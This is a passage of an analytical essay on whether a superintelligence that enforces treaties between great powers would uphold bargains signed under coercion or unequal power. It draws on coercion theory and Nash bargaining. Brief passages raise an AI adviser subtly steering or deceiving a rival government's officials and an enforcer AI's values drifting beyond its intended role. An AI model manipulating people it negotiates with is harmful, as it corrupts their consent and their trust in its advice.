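# Coerced Consent and Unequal Bargaining Power in Agreements Enforced by a Superintelligence

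## What it means for a superintelligence to guarantee agreements

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Most writing on what such a system should do, assuming its builders can make it follow their intentions, is about which values it should have and whose. Some writers would give it the narrower job of enforcing agreements that people and states make for themselves. It would enforce treaties as courts and police enforce leases and house sales. No institution now does this for the great powers.

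Guaranteeing an agreement seems harmless, even generous, only if both sides wanted it. Some agreements are voluntary in name only, because one side signed under threat or was about to lose a race and had no better option. Human institutions enforce such agreements unevenly, and many eventually lapse, but a superintelligence that never failed to enforce them could hold the weaker side to them indefinitely.

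### Why states cannot simply promise

Suppose two neighbouring states each keep an army mainly because the other has one. Both would be richer without the expense. One offers to disarm first if its neighbour promises to leave it alone, and the neighbour may make that promise sincerely. But once the first state has no army, the neighbour could easily take a province. Only the neighbour's goodwill would prevent this, and its next government may not share that goodwill. The first state can foresee this, so both keep their armies. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot bind its future self to keep it.

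Advanced AI could make it much harder for states to make credible commitments. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call a commitment credible when adversaries believe the state will uphold it, and they find that the usual ways of earning that belief work poorly here. A state can make a large sacrifice up front to show good faith, but a state that meant to dominate its rivals would gladly do the same to gain time free from attack. A state can also stake its reputation, but reputation matters to states that will need partners later, and one with overwhelming power may need nobody. Even a state with good intentions may change them when its leaders change or when it gains that power.

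Patell and Guest do not think restraint is hopeless. Rivals may need only modest reassurance to refrain from war if they are unsure whether the United States will gain such power or keep it for long. The hardest case is when a single state is certain to pull ahead, which is also when its rivals most need the promise.

Within a country, a third party can enforce agreements. A bank lends to a stranger because it can go to court if the stranger stops paying. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal to build treaty verification into AI chips, describes a trusted third party as the ideal for AI agreements as well, since it could inspect each side without revealing secrets and could also enforce the rules. The paper proposes using chips instead because, it argues, it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that every major power would trust with that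 authority.

### Singletons and guarantors

The usual term for a world with such a body at its head is "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as territory and taxation. The definition is deliberately broad, so a democratic world republic could qualify, as could a dictatorship or even a self-enforcing moral code that everyone followed.

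Bostrom remarked that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life and act "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", guaranteeing security, for example. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, but a bad one could ruin the whole civilisation. When a single state goes wrong today, others may overtake or invade it, and some of its people can leave. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other states to intervene and nowhere else to go.

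A *guarantor superintelligence* is a superintelligent system that enforces agreements made by others but does not choose policy for them. To hold great powers to their treaties, it would have to be stronger than any of them and safe from their attempts to disable it, so a guarantor that worked would very probably be a singleton, even though it would not choose policy. It is unclear whether anyone can build such a system. Patell and Guest describe making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests as an unsolved technical problem, and making a refusal persist through successive generations of AI would presumably be harder still.

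To test the arguments, it helps to set that trouble aside and assume *perfect enforcement*, which detects every breach, cannot be resisted, and does not weaken with time. This is an idealisation, and not all the proposals below need it, but it separates two kinds of worry. Better engineering might help if a coerced treaty does harm because the enforcer is unreliable, but if the treaty does harm even under a flawless enforcer, the fault lies in the treaty or in the decision to enforce it.

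### What the proposals would enforce

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes an early version of an unobtrusive enforcer. Yudkowsky thought it likely that a benevolent superintelligence would become a kind of operating system for the Solar System, which he called the Sysop. People could do as they liked with the matter they owned, but a command to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would fail. The Sysop would also stop anyone from creating minds in order to torment them, and would leave everything else to individual choice. Everyone then alive would be offered an equal share of the Solar System at the start. More recent proposals mostly start from existing states, with whatever power they already have.

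*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) is the closest of these proposals to a diplomatic plan. A night-watchman state, an idea from political theory that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised, protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does almost nothing more. Neyman would give an artificial superintelligence (ASI) those duties among nations, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China that averts an all-out race. The major powers would first agree on a document setting out the watchman's duties, then build the watchman openly enough for each to check that it had no hidden loyalties.

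The watchman's central job would be to prevent invasions and mass-casualty terrorism. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the attack could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without hurting people. It would also block any rival superintelligence that might threaten its ability to do this. The agreement might need exceptions to get everyone to sign, and Neyman regretfully mentions a carve-out for Taiwan as a possibility. The watchman would not decide how to divide up the universe.

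The watchman would also have two duties that go well beyond keeping the peace. It would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, and it would prevent extortion in negotiations. Neyman explains the first with an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other powers its parts of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. He would call such a treaty illegitimate today, partly because the signatories did not speak for later generations and partly because they had no idea what they were giving up. Both this judgement and a ban on extortion are judgements about consent. A reader replying to the post objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, since they use leverage over the other side. Neyman suggests that the watchman might settle ambiguities in its rules by working out a fair bargain among the world's powers in proportion to their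 power. It is unclear how a standard of fairness that gives more to the powerful would fit with a rule meant to protect the weak from extortion.

There is also an argument that rivals could end up with an enforcer without anyone designing it as a peacekeeper. War destroys things that both sides want, so even a state almost sure of victory would rather be given what it was going to win than fight for it. Some settlement that both sides prefer to war therefore nearly always exists, but neither side can trust the other to keep it, and each has reason to hide or exaggerate its strength. AI systems might remove both obstacles by holding the weapons under fixed rules and by examining each side's secrets without passing them on. Rivals who did not know which of them would win could then give up their hard power in exchange for a guaranteed settlement. The American states did something similar on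 a smaller scale when they handed military power to a federal government.

In this case, the AI would enforce whatever settlement the parties had agreed to. The settlement might begin with a few limits on weapons and grow to cover most of what states fight over, and the parties might prefer to make it permanent so that nobody could reopen these disputes by force. It would not necessarily be fair, because its terms would reflect each side's strength on the day it signed. It might also come too late, since a frightened state could attack before anyone had built an enforcer it trusted.

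Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for signing agreements early. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The paper's main example is an agreement in which the United States and China divide future resources while neither knows who would otherwise come to dominate. Each gives up a chance at nearly everything in exchange for protection against ending up with nearly nothing. Once one of them is confident of winning, it has a strong reason to break the deal, and neither sanctions nor a damaged reputation will deter it.

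Forethought considers several remedies. The two powers might grow in step, so that each could always punish a small breach, or each might install AI systems that would penalise its own government for defecting. The remedy closest to a guarantor is an impartial military, built jointly and strong enough to deter defection, under the control of AI systems that can act only to uphold the agreement and keep order. Attempts to create a world police force made up of people have always faced the problem that a force strong enough to be credible is also worth capturing. Forethought suggests that an AI enforcer might avoid this problem if both sides designed its motives together and could check that nobody had tampered with them. Forethought is unsure whether any of these remedies would work, though more hopeful than not, and it allows that a deal could be worth signing even with some risk of collapse.

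Actual diplomacy is nowhere near such guarantees. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification. In November the US Treasury Secretary said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An AI that commanded an impartial army would be hard to reconcile with that agreement, unless the governments counted writing its instructions as taking part.

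### Why the idea appeals to people who distrust rulers

Anyone who builds a superintelligence to run the world has to decide what a good world is. People often disagree deeply about that, and a mistake could be impossible to correct. A superintelligence that only guarantees agreements appears to avoid this decision. A judge can enforce the sale of a house without deciding whether it was a good purchase. Similarly, a guarantor could serve a religious state and a secular one without taking sides, and it seems to need no values beyond respect for consent.

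Forethought's underlying case is that a voluntary agreement improves all the parties' prospects by their own standards and hurts nobody else. Neyman also hopes that a watchman that only keeps the peace would let people put off the larger questions until they are wiser and safer.

Several readers of Neyman's post were unpersuaded. One doubted that an AI trained to be a good watchman would have only a watchman's values, because training on one kind of behaviour tends to change an AI's character more widely. Another thought that handing all force to a single machine was already a mass loss of power, however little the machine intervened. Both objections are about the enforcer, but the agreements pose a separate problem even if the enforcer is as modest and reliable as its designers hoped.

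### The leader and the follower

Suppose two powers are racing to build superintelligence. Both believe that the winner could gain a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources. At first neither can tell who will win, so a treaty that divided those resources about equally would suit them both. But they argue over details and still haven't signed anything when one of them, the leader, begins to pull ahead.

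The leader now proposes a treaty under which it will own almost everything beyond the two countries' present borders. The other power, the follower, will keep its territory and a small share of the rest, and a jointly built superintelligence will hold both sides to the terms. The follower's advisers can find no better option. If the follower refuses, the race continues, and it will probably lose and be left with whatever the leader chooses to leave it. So it signs, and by its own estimate it is better off.

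The leader may have only described a future that analysts on both sides already expected, or it may have warned in private that a refusal would bring a blockade. The treaty could have the same text and signatures in either case, so a guarantor that looked only at the document would enforce it in the same way.

Unequal treaties have seldom been permanent. Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas, but one of Neyman's readers observed that they often renegotiated it, while the rest of the world almost completely ignored it. A perfectly enforced bargain might last for ever, because the follower could not gradually stop complying or wait for the leader to grow weak, and the leader would have little reason to reopen terms that favoured it.

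It is also unclear whether the enforcer must ask how the follower came to consent. If it never asks, it will treat a signature as sufficient consent and uphold even a treaty that one side signed under threat of force. If it does ask, it needs a view of which kinds of pressure are wrong, and that requires a larger set of values than its supporters had in mind. Courts deal with the same problem in ordinary contracts through the doctrine of duress, which lets a party escape an agreement induced by an improper threat that left it no reasonable alternative. Such an agreement is *voidable*, meaning it binds unless the wronged party chooses to cancel it. Forethought cites duress as a precedent for unwinding bad early deals, but notes that courts apply such doctrines only in fairly extreme cases, and a follower that signed merely because it was losing might not qualify.

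## Which kinds of pressure make consent invalid

Almost everyone who signs a contract is under some pressure. A tenant needs somewhere to live and a shop needs stock before Christmas, but nobody thinks this makes their agreements invalid. Other kinds of pressure do invalidate consent, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about where to draw the line. The follower is close to that line because it is losing a race but is not under attack.

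### Threats, hard choices, exploitation and ignorance

A state that says it never really agreed to a treaty could mean that the other side threatened it, or that nobody threatened it but it had no decent alternative. It could also mean that the other side used the state's weak position to extract unfair terms, or that the state didn't understand what it was signing. People often confuse these complaints, although they have quite different effects on the claim that the signature was voluntary.

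Threats undermine consent more than any other kind of pressure. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) observe that everyone agrees a highwayman who says "your money or your life" does not receive the money with valid consent. A person at gunpoint still weighs the options and may choose quite sensibly, so the consent isn't invalid simply because fear overwhelms the victim's will. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, use two cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty to argue that what matters is what the person threatens to do. In both cases, a customer demands entry to a nightclub's VIP area, and the owner, who is short of money, gives in. The customer threatens to stop coming in the first case and to spread false rumours in the second. Either would cost the club $1,000 in profit, so the pressure is identical, yet the owner's consent seems valid in the first case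 and invalid in the second.

Hard circumstances are different, because a lack of acceptable alternatives does not by itself invalidate consent. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* shows this with the example of a patient whose surgeon tells him he will die within a day without an operation, and adds that he cannot resist the offer precisely because it is so good for him. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Kiener and Patterson quote, explained why the law should not treat such consent as void. People hope never to have cancer or be close to starvation, but if it happens they want to be able to authorise surgery or accept an unattractive job. A rule that dire need invalidates consent would take away that power when they most needed it.

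*Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* argues, against this view, that social circumstances, and the beliefs people form in them, can pressure someone into joining a clinical trial without impairing their self-control. That may well be true of how the choice feels, but it does not answer Wertheimer's point, since the addict might still be worse off if nobody could accept their consent.

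Exploitation concerns the fairness of an agreement's terms, and a person may validly consent to unjust ones. Suppose a seller meets a hiker lost in the desert and takes unfair advantage of her by charging $1,000 for a bottle of water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) notes that she is better off than with no sale but worse off than with a fair one. John Locke thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100, but he saw nothing wrong with selling corn at a high price in a town close to famine, where every buyer paid the same. Two powers dividing the future have no market price to consult, so a fair share between them is harder to determine.

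Finally, someone can sign under no pressure and still not have consented to what the document does. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that a competent person who acts voluntarily must also understand what she is authorising for her consent to be valid. The signatories of Neyman's imaginary treaty of 1700 could hardly have understood what they were signing.

### What would have happened and what should have

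To threaten someone is to propose making them worse off if they refuse, and to make them an offer is to propose making them better off if they agree. To warn them is to tell them about something that will happen anyway. Calling someone "worse off" requires comparing their situation with another, which philosophers call the *baseline*.

Robert Nozick raised the difficulty in his 1969 essay "Coercion". According to Kiener's encyclopedia article, also titled *Coercion*, Nozick distinguished two baselines, the course of events that people would normally expect and the course that morality requires. The highwayman's demand is a threat by either baseline, since people neither expect strangers to shoot them nor deserve it. But Nozick also imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs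 a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, because the slave would otherwise be beaten, but it is a threat compared with what the owner ought to do, because nobody should beat the slave or own him at all.

Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would rather live in the world where nobody beats him, so the owner's proposal counts as a threat. Critics have objected that it is odd to base the distinction between threats and offers on the recipient's preferences. The rule does at least explain why a threat doesn't become an offer just because the recipient has been mistreated for a long time.

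Wertheimer gave rights a more central place, holding that one party coerces another by threatening to deprive it of something it has a moral or legal right to unless it does as asked. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*, a paper on medical ethics, illustrates this with two examples. In the first, a charity worker who runs a publicly funded soup kitchen tells a hungry person who qualifies for a meal that he must bring a bottle of wine to get it. The worker coerces him, because he has a right to the meal. In the second, a host tells a visiting acquaintance to bring wine if she wants dinner. This is not coercion, because she has no right to the dinner.

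Wertheimer added that the victim must be justified in giving in. Someone might be justified in damaging a car to avoid having their arm cut off, but not in killing someone to keep their flowers from being trampled. He accepted that different baselines suit different questions, but deciding whether consent is valid generally requires the baseline of rights.

The main objection is that this account depends on a theory of rights, which may be the very thing in dispute. The research paper gives an example of a disagreement that a shared definition of coercion did not settle, though not as an objection. The US agency that oversees research on human subjects ruled that investigators could not require patients to donate leftover tissue in order to join a trial that might help them. The agency thought this requirement was coercive because it believed patients had a right to join without donating.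 The paper accepts the same definition of coercion but concludes that the requirement is not coercive, because it denies that patients have any such right.

Other philosophers try to define coercion without moral terms. They give the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot", which looks coercive even when it is legitimate. But Kiener reports that they often admit their definitions cannot directly explain when coercion invalidates consent. To explain this, they too may need to judge which pressures are wrong or which alternatives are too harmful. Dougherty lists several rival answers. Wertheimer requires that the threatened act violate a right, while David Owens requires only that the person who receives the consent wrongs the person who gives it in the process of obtaining it.

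### Elhauge's world without threats

In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge (2016) tries to replace the moral question with a factual one. When a supplier threatens to stop deliveries unless the buyer pays more, and stopping would be lawful, courts sometimes enforce the new price. In other cases they refuse, calling the threat "improper" or "in bad faith" without clearly defining those terms. Elhauge suggests imagining that nobody could make the threat and asking whether the threatened act would still have happened. If so, the threat is an *uncontrived warning* and the agreement should bind; otherwise it is *contrived* and the agreement should not stand.

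Suppose a supplier is due to deliver parts at an agreed price but demands a higher one. The possible outcomes are the original contract (C), the modified contract (M) and no delivery (T). The buyer gives in reluctantly, so it ranks them C > M > T. The supplier likes M best, or it would not have asked. Its ranking of C and T is what matters.

- If the supplier's order is M > C > T, it would rather deliver at the old price than not deliver. Had it been unable to threaten, it would have delivered. The threat is contrived.
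- If its order is M > T > C, perhaps because its costs have soared, it would rather stop than deliver at the old price. Had it been unable to say anything, it would simply have stopped. It has given an uncontrived warning.

Elhauge argues for enforcing the second kind of agreement because, if the supplier said nothing, it would stop delivering and both sides would be worse off than with the higher price. If a supplier doesn't make a contrived threat, the buyer keeps the contract it wanted. The supplier loses the extra money, but Elhauge argues that even suppliers do better over time when such threats are unprofitable. If the change to the contract creates more value than it destroys, the supplier can offer the buyer a bonus to agree and doesn't need a threat. If the change destroys value, the prospect of such threats makes buyers wary of relying on contracts, so they offer worse terms from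 the start. Some contrived threats also fail, and the threatener may then carry them out, which hurts both sides.

None of this depends on whether the threatener means well or how it words the message. Motive is useful only as evidence of what the threatener would otherwise have done, since a party with no other reason to do something would probably not have done it. A party can credibly threaten something it would never have done for its own sake. For example, a supplier can withhold parts one day at a time, expecting the buyer to give in before the delay costs the supplier much. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004), in *Credible Coercion*, would instead ask whether the threat was credible, arguing that cancelling an agreement can hurt a victim whose coercer was ready to carry out the threat.

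Elhauge objects that Nozick never said what morality requires, which leaves half of his baseline undefined. He also objects that Nozick sometimes compared the threat with what the victim expected before hearing it. Nearly everyone with a contract expects performance, so that comparison would condemn every unexpected warning of a breach. Elhauge's most interesting objection is that the moral baseline changes the result only when the threatener would have done the immoral thing anyway. In those cases, he argues, refusing to enforce the bargain just means that the immoral thing happens. By this reasoning, if a rule protected Nozick's slave from the owner's bargain, the owner would beat him as usual.

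The argument is powerful, but it works less well as a replacement for rights than Elhauge suggests. He limits his test to threats of lawful acts and leaves unlawful ones to other rules, so the test depends on the law having already decided who is entitled to what. That is a fair assumption between private companies, but there is far less settled law between two powers racing to build a superintelligence, so the test is less useful there.

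### Bombs and drowning swimmers

The five cases in the table show how far the approaches differ. The expected baseline is what would normally have happened, and the owed baseline is what the parties have a right to, as in Wertheimer's account.

| Case | Expected baseline | Owed baseline | World without threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sign or we bomb you" | Threat | Threat | Contrived, and unlawful in any case |
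| A rescuer charges a drowning person everything | Usually an offer | Threat, if rescue is a duty | Contrived, if the rescuer would have helped anyway |
| "Sign or we build it first, as we would anyway" | Offer | Depends on who has a right to the future | Uncontrived, if true |
| A leader speeds up only to gain leverage | Depends on when the forecast was current | Depends on the same right | Contrived |
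| One side has a far weaker adviser | No threat | No threat | No threat |

"Sign or we bomb you" looks like an easy case. The follower did not expect to be bombed and has a right not to be, and a leader that wanted only a signature would have had no reason to bomb if it could not make threats. The case is harder if the leader had already decided to bomb and now offers to call off the attack in exchange for a signature. The bombs would have fallen even if threats were impossible, so the proposal is technically an uncontrived warning. Elhauge would presumably condemn it because bombing is unlawful. Yet his argument against Nozick seems to apply here too, since refusing to honour the treaty might mean that the bombs fall. Anyone who still thinks the follower's consent is worthless, as most people surely would, is relying on its right not to be attacked rather than on a prediction of what the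 leader would have done.

In another case, a boat owner will throw a drowning swimmer a rope only if the swimmer signs over everything he owns. By Wertheimer's standard, this is coercion if the swimmer has a right to an easy and safe rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* points out that if he has no such right, the boat owner can demand an exorbitant price without threatening or coercing him. This uncomfortable result depends entirely on a disputed question about the duty to rescue.

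Elhauge discusses a real case of this type, in which three whaling ships came across another stranded on rocks in the Arctic just before the winter of 1849 and bought its whale oil for very little. The US Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale. The buyers argued that the sale left the stranded ship better off than if they had sailed away, but the Court rejected that comparison. The standard rate for salvage would have given the buyers a handsome profit. Elhauge reasons that they would therefore have taken the oil at that rate if they had been unable to demand a lower price, which makes their threat to leave it contrived.

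Oddly, the same reasoning favors a truly heartless boat owner over a decent one. A decent owner who only pretends that he will let the swimmer drown makes a contrived threat, so the swimmer can keep his property, but an owner who really would have gone on his way gives an uncontrived warning and has a better claim to be paid. Elhauge could reply that the swimmer is alive because of the bargain. He could also say that a demand for everything is contrived if a much smaller payment would have been enough. He makes this second argument about changes to an existing contract. In one example, a foundry whose metal costs have risen refuses to supply castings at the agreed 50 cents. It may hold out for 55 cents, the price its rivals charge, but not for 75. In a rescue, though, he relies on a standard salvage price to show what would have been enough, and he says that the result depends on having one.

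### The race, where nobody need threaten anything

Suppose the leader says to the follower, "Sign, or we will build it first, as we would anyway." If this is true, the statement is clearly an uncontrived warning under Elhauge's test, because the leader would still be racing even if it could make no threats. The follower's signature should therefore bind. By the expected baseline, the treaty is an offer, since it gives the follower more than it could otherwise expect.

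Applying Wertheimer's approach requires first deciding what the follower has a right to. If resources beyond the Earth belong to whoever reaches them first, the leader is offering to give away some of what it would own. If every state or every person has a claim to a share, the leader is threatening to take what belongs to others and offering to return some of it. Yudkowsky's early proposal, in which everyone starts with an equal share of the Solar System, assumes something like the second view. But the treaty exists partly to settle who gets what, so it would be strange to have to settle that before deciding whether anyone had validly agreed to the treaty. Nozick's rule has the same problem. It uses the moral baseline whenever the follower prefers it, and the follower would prefer a baseline on which it owned half the galaxies.

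Elhauge's answer is also less clear because the leader may be certain to keep racing without being certain to win. Elhauge counts a threat as contrived if it overstates the odds of what would have happened anyway. A leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning would therefore be making a contrived threat if it said it was certain to win, but stating the true odds would be a fair warning.

The leader might also say that a follower that refuses will get nothing after the leader wins. A leader in control of nearly all future resources could let the follower live very well on a trivial share of them. If it would have done so in a world without threats, then "you will get nothing" is contrived even though the race is real. The leader would probably make this threat in the same message as its statement about the race. A guarantor that applied the test would have to separate the two and predict how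 a victorious government would act if it had never had a chance to bargain, which is much harder than working out whether a foundry would have delivered some castings.

If the leader demanded 95 per cent of the future but would have stopped racing for 80 per cent, its refusal to take less looks contrived, like the foundry's demand for 75 cents. But a share of the future has no market price to compare with the leader's demand. Elhauge concedes that his test is "not helpful" when two parties divide a gain that neither could get from anyone else, because each is refusing terms that it would in fact accept. So the test can show that the race itself was not a contrived threat and still leave open whether the leader's share was extortionate.

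If both governments can see the same forecasts, the follower may ask for terms before the leader says anything. There would then be no proposal from the leader to which these tests could apply. The follower's position seems similar to that of the patient with cancer, whose consent to surgery is valid although he has no real choice. But the surgeon did not cause the cancer, whereas the leader is running the race that the follower fears. Kiener and Patterson think that duress must come from the other party's conduct and not from circumstances alone, but they accept that the two are often hard to tell apart. They suggest asking whether the power to make binding agreements is still valuable to the party in that situation, or whether the other side's involvement has destroyed that value. A follower that could secure a decent minimum by signing would probably want to keep that power.

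The philosopher David Zimmerman took a broader view of coercion that might include the silent race. As Kiener describes it, an offer can coerce if the person making it also keeps the recipient from something better, as when an employer offers someone a badly paid job while preventing them from finding work elsewhere. A leader that cut off the follower's supply of chips and then offered it a small share would fit that description well. A leader that simply did better research would fit it less well, although its win would also keep the follower from a better outcome. The follower was trying to win too, and would presumably have offered similar terms had it been ahead. Unless the loser had a right to the outcome it lost, it seems a stretch to say that an honest winner coerced it merely by being ahead.

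### Speeding up to gain leverage

The tests diverge more sharply if the leader would have preferred a slow and careful programme but doubled its spending to frighten the follower into signing. By the time it makes the threat, the data centres exist and it really will build the system first. Elhauge would still call the threat contrived, because the leader would not have built the data centres if it could not make threats. He gives the example of a supplier that makes its threat to break a contract believable by deliberately taking on debt so that it could not pay full damages.

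The economist Thomas Schelling defined a warning differently. In his view, a party gives a warning rather than a threat if carrying out the act would already be in its own interest just before it speaks. A leader that had finished its preparations in advance would be giving a warning. Under Wertheimer's approach, the leader might not be making a threat either, since if racing violates no right, racing faster presumably violates none. Elhauge's test is therefore stricter than Wertheimer's here, although it is looser in the case of the slave, whose owner would have beaten him anyway.

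Elhauge's test at least identifies something a follower could reasonably resent, which is that the leader made the danger worse to get something in return for reducing it. This would be difficult to prove because states also race for profit, for security and out of fear of each other, so a leader could nearly always give an independent reason for its haste. Courts ask for an objective reason or a concrete benefit because anger and spite are easy to fake, but strategic necessity is almost as easy to claim. Even if the follower had proof, a world without threats would still include a slower race, which the follower might also have lost.

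### When one side has the better adviser

In the last case nobody applies pressure, so the tests for threats do not apply. Both powers use AI systems to draft and assess the treaty, but the leader's system is far more capable. The follower's system approves a clause about unclaimed resources because it fails to predict that the clause will eventually give nearly everything to the leader. If anything went wrong, it was that the follower did not understand what it was agreeing to.

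The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes valid consent in medicine as voluntary, informed and given by someone with sufficient capacity. Medicine sets a demanding standard because doctors have a duty to explain the operation. Negotiating rivals do not usually have to explain the terms to each other, and a company with a mediocre lawyer is still bound by what it signs. But the difference between two AI advisers could be much greater than the difference between two lawyers. If the follower's adviser could not have understood the clause even after a patient explanation, the follower would be closer to a child signing a mortgage than to a company with a poor lawyer.

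It also matters whether the leader's system merely understood more or used its advantage to distort the follower's thinking. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* argues that a clinical investigator who sabotages a volunteer's decision-making makes the volunteer's consent invalid. It cites Owens's view that an influence invalidates consent when it wrongs the person consenting. A rival government lacks the investigator's professional duty to respect the volunteer's judgement, but it would still wrong the follower by deceiving it. A sufficiently capable system might also steer the follower's officials without lying.

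A weak adviser also makes the other cases harder to judge. To tell a warning from a contrived threat, the follower must know what the leader would have done if it could not make threats, and most of the evidence is in the leader's plans and forecasts. The leader's system could prepare a convincing record of reasons unrelated to the threat for every step of the race, and the follower's adviser might be unable to find the flaw.

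## How unequal power sets the terms of a bargain

Two parties that would both gain from an agreement still have to divide the gain. A family that must sell its house before moving abroad next week will probably accept a lower price than one that can wait until spring, even if the buyer threatens neither. Bargaining theory explains the difference by what each side would get without an agreement, and it can put rough numbers on the treaty between the leader and the follower.

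### Nash's rule

The best-known rule for predicting a bargain comes from the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). The rule compares each possible deal with the outcome if there is no deal, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. It multiplies the two parties' gains over that outcome and picks the deal with the largest product.

Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on how to split it, and both get nothing if they don't. An even split maximizes the product of their gains, at 2,500. Now suppose one of them would get $40 even without a deal. The best split becomes $70 to $30, because each then gains $30 over what they would have had. The person with the better fallback gets the larger share even without mentioning that fallback.

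Nash's rule of multiplying the parties' gains is the only rule that satisfies four modest assumptions, which Binmore (1988) sets out in *Social Contract II*. First, each party must gain something. Second, the answer must not depend on the scale used to measure how much a party values an outcome, just as a day is no warmer in Fahrenheit than in Celsius. Third, if the parties would choose a deal from a list, they must still choose it after some of the deals they rejected are removed. Fourth, parties in identical positions must do equally well.

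The assumption about crossing out rejected deals is the most disputed. Binmore defends it by looking at how people might haggle. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns making offers, and each loses something by waiting. As the time between offers shrinks, the result approaches Nash's, except that the more impatient party gets less. Binmore is emphatic that Nash's rule only predicts what self-interested bargainers would do and has no merit as a standard of fairness.

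### The race in numbers

In Forethought's model of the race, each power now controls 10 units of resources. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall back to 1. Both value resources on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 1 unit is worth 0 and 10,000 units are worth 4. At even odds, racing is worth 2 on average to each side, the same as having 100 units for certain. A treaty could instead give each of them 5,000 units.

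Nash's rule picks exactly that split, because the two sides are in the same position. Now suppose the leader's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent. Racing is worth 3.6 to the leader, or about 3,981 guaranteed units, and 0.4 to the follower, or about 2.5 units. If the leader's share is x, Nash's rule picks the x that maximises

(log x − 3.6) × (log(10,000 − x) − 0.4)

with logarithms to base 10. The leader gets about 8,850 units and the follower about 1,150.

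An even split yields a low product of the two sides' gains over racing because the leader barely gains from it. If the treaty moved 100 units from the follower to the leader, starting at 5,000 each, the leader's gain would grow by nearly 9 per cent and the follower's would shrink by about 0.3 per cent. Further transfers keep raising the product until a small transfer would increase the leader's gain by the same percentage as it reduces the follower's.

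| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the follower would accept | Nash split (leader to follower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 5,000 to 5,000 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 7,360 to 2,640 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 8,850 to 1,150 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9,850 to 150 |

The set-up, the figure of 100 units and the formula for the least each side would accept come from Forethought. The Nash splits and the other splits below are new calculations from the same model, and they depend heavily on how governments value resources. If each extra unit were worth as much as the last, racing would be worth as much on average as any treaty, and the two powers would have nothing to bargain over.

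Forethought also calculates that both sides would prefer an even split to racing as long as the leader's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent. At 90 per cent, the leader would still accept 5,000 units if necessary, but Nash's rule predicts that it will get more. In this model the follower's share is slightly larger than its chance of winning, so the treaty roughly converts each side's odds into a guaranteed share. Neyman's suggestion that a watchman should work out a fair bargain in proportion to power would presumably produce a similar split.

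The follower's share has fallen from 5,000 units to 1,150, even though the leader has not threatened anyone. At most, the leader has told the follower what both governments already knew.

### Accepting less than one has now

The follower could do much worse if the leader can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A rational follower should then accept anything above 2.5 units, so the leader can keep almost all of the 10,000. Binmore points out that only the rules of the game stop the other party from making a counter-offer. A leader that wanted to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would need some way to bind itself to ending the talks if the follower refused.

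The follower should accept an offer of slightly more than 2.5 units, even though that is only about a quarter of the 10 units it controls today. Once the leader's chance of winning passes 75 per cent, the follower would accept less than it has now, because losing the race would be worse.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) discusses bargains between people and advanced AI, but its argument applies to any two parties with unequal power. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. When the stronger party can harm the weaker one, that may be less than the weaker party would have had if the two had never met. An agreement can therefore be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker party worse off than it would have been on its own.

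This qualifies Forethought's claim that a voluntary agreement improves everyone's prospects. Such an agreement leaves everyone better off than racing would, but maybe not better off than if nobody had been racing.

### Why a pause could matter so much

Binmore argues that economists often use the wrong no-deal outcome, a point that could help the follower a great deal. In a wage dispute, the workers could leave for other jobs or stay on strike while the talks continue. Unless someone can commit to leaving, he argues, the split depends on what each side gets during the strike. The option of leaving for good only sets a floor, since nobody will accept less than they could get elsewhere.

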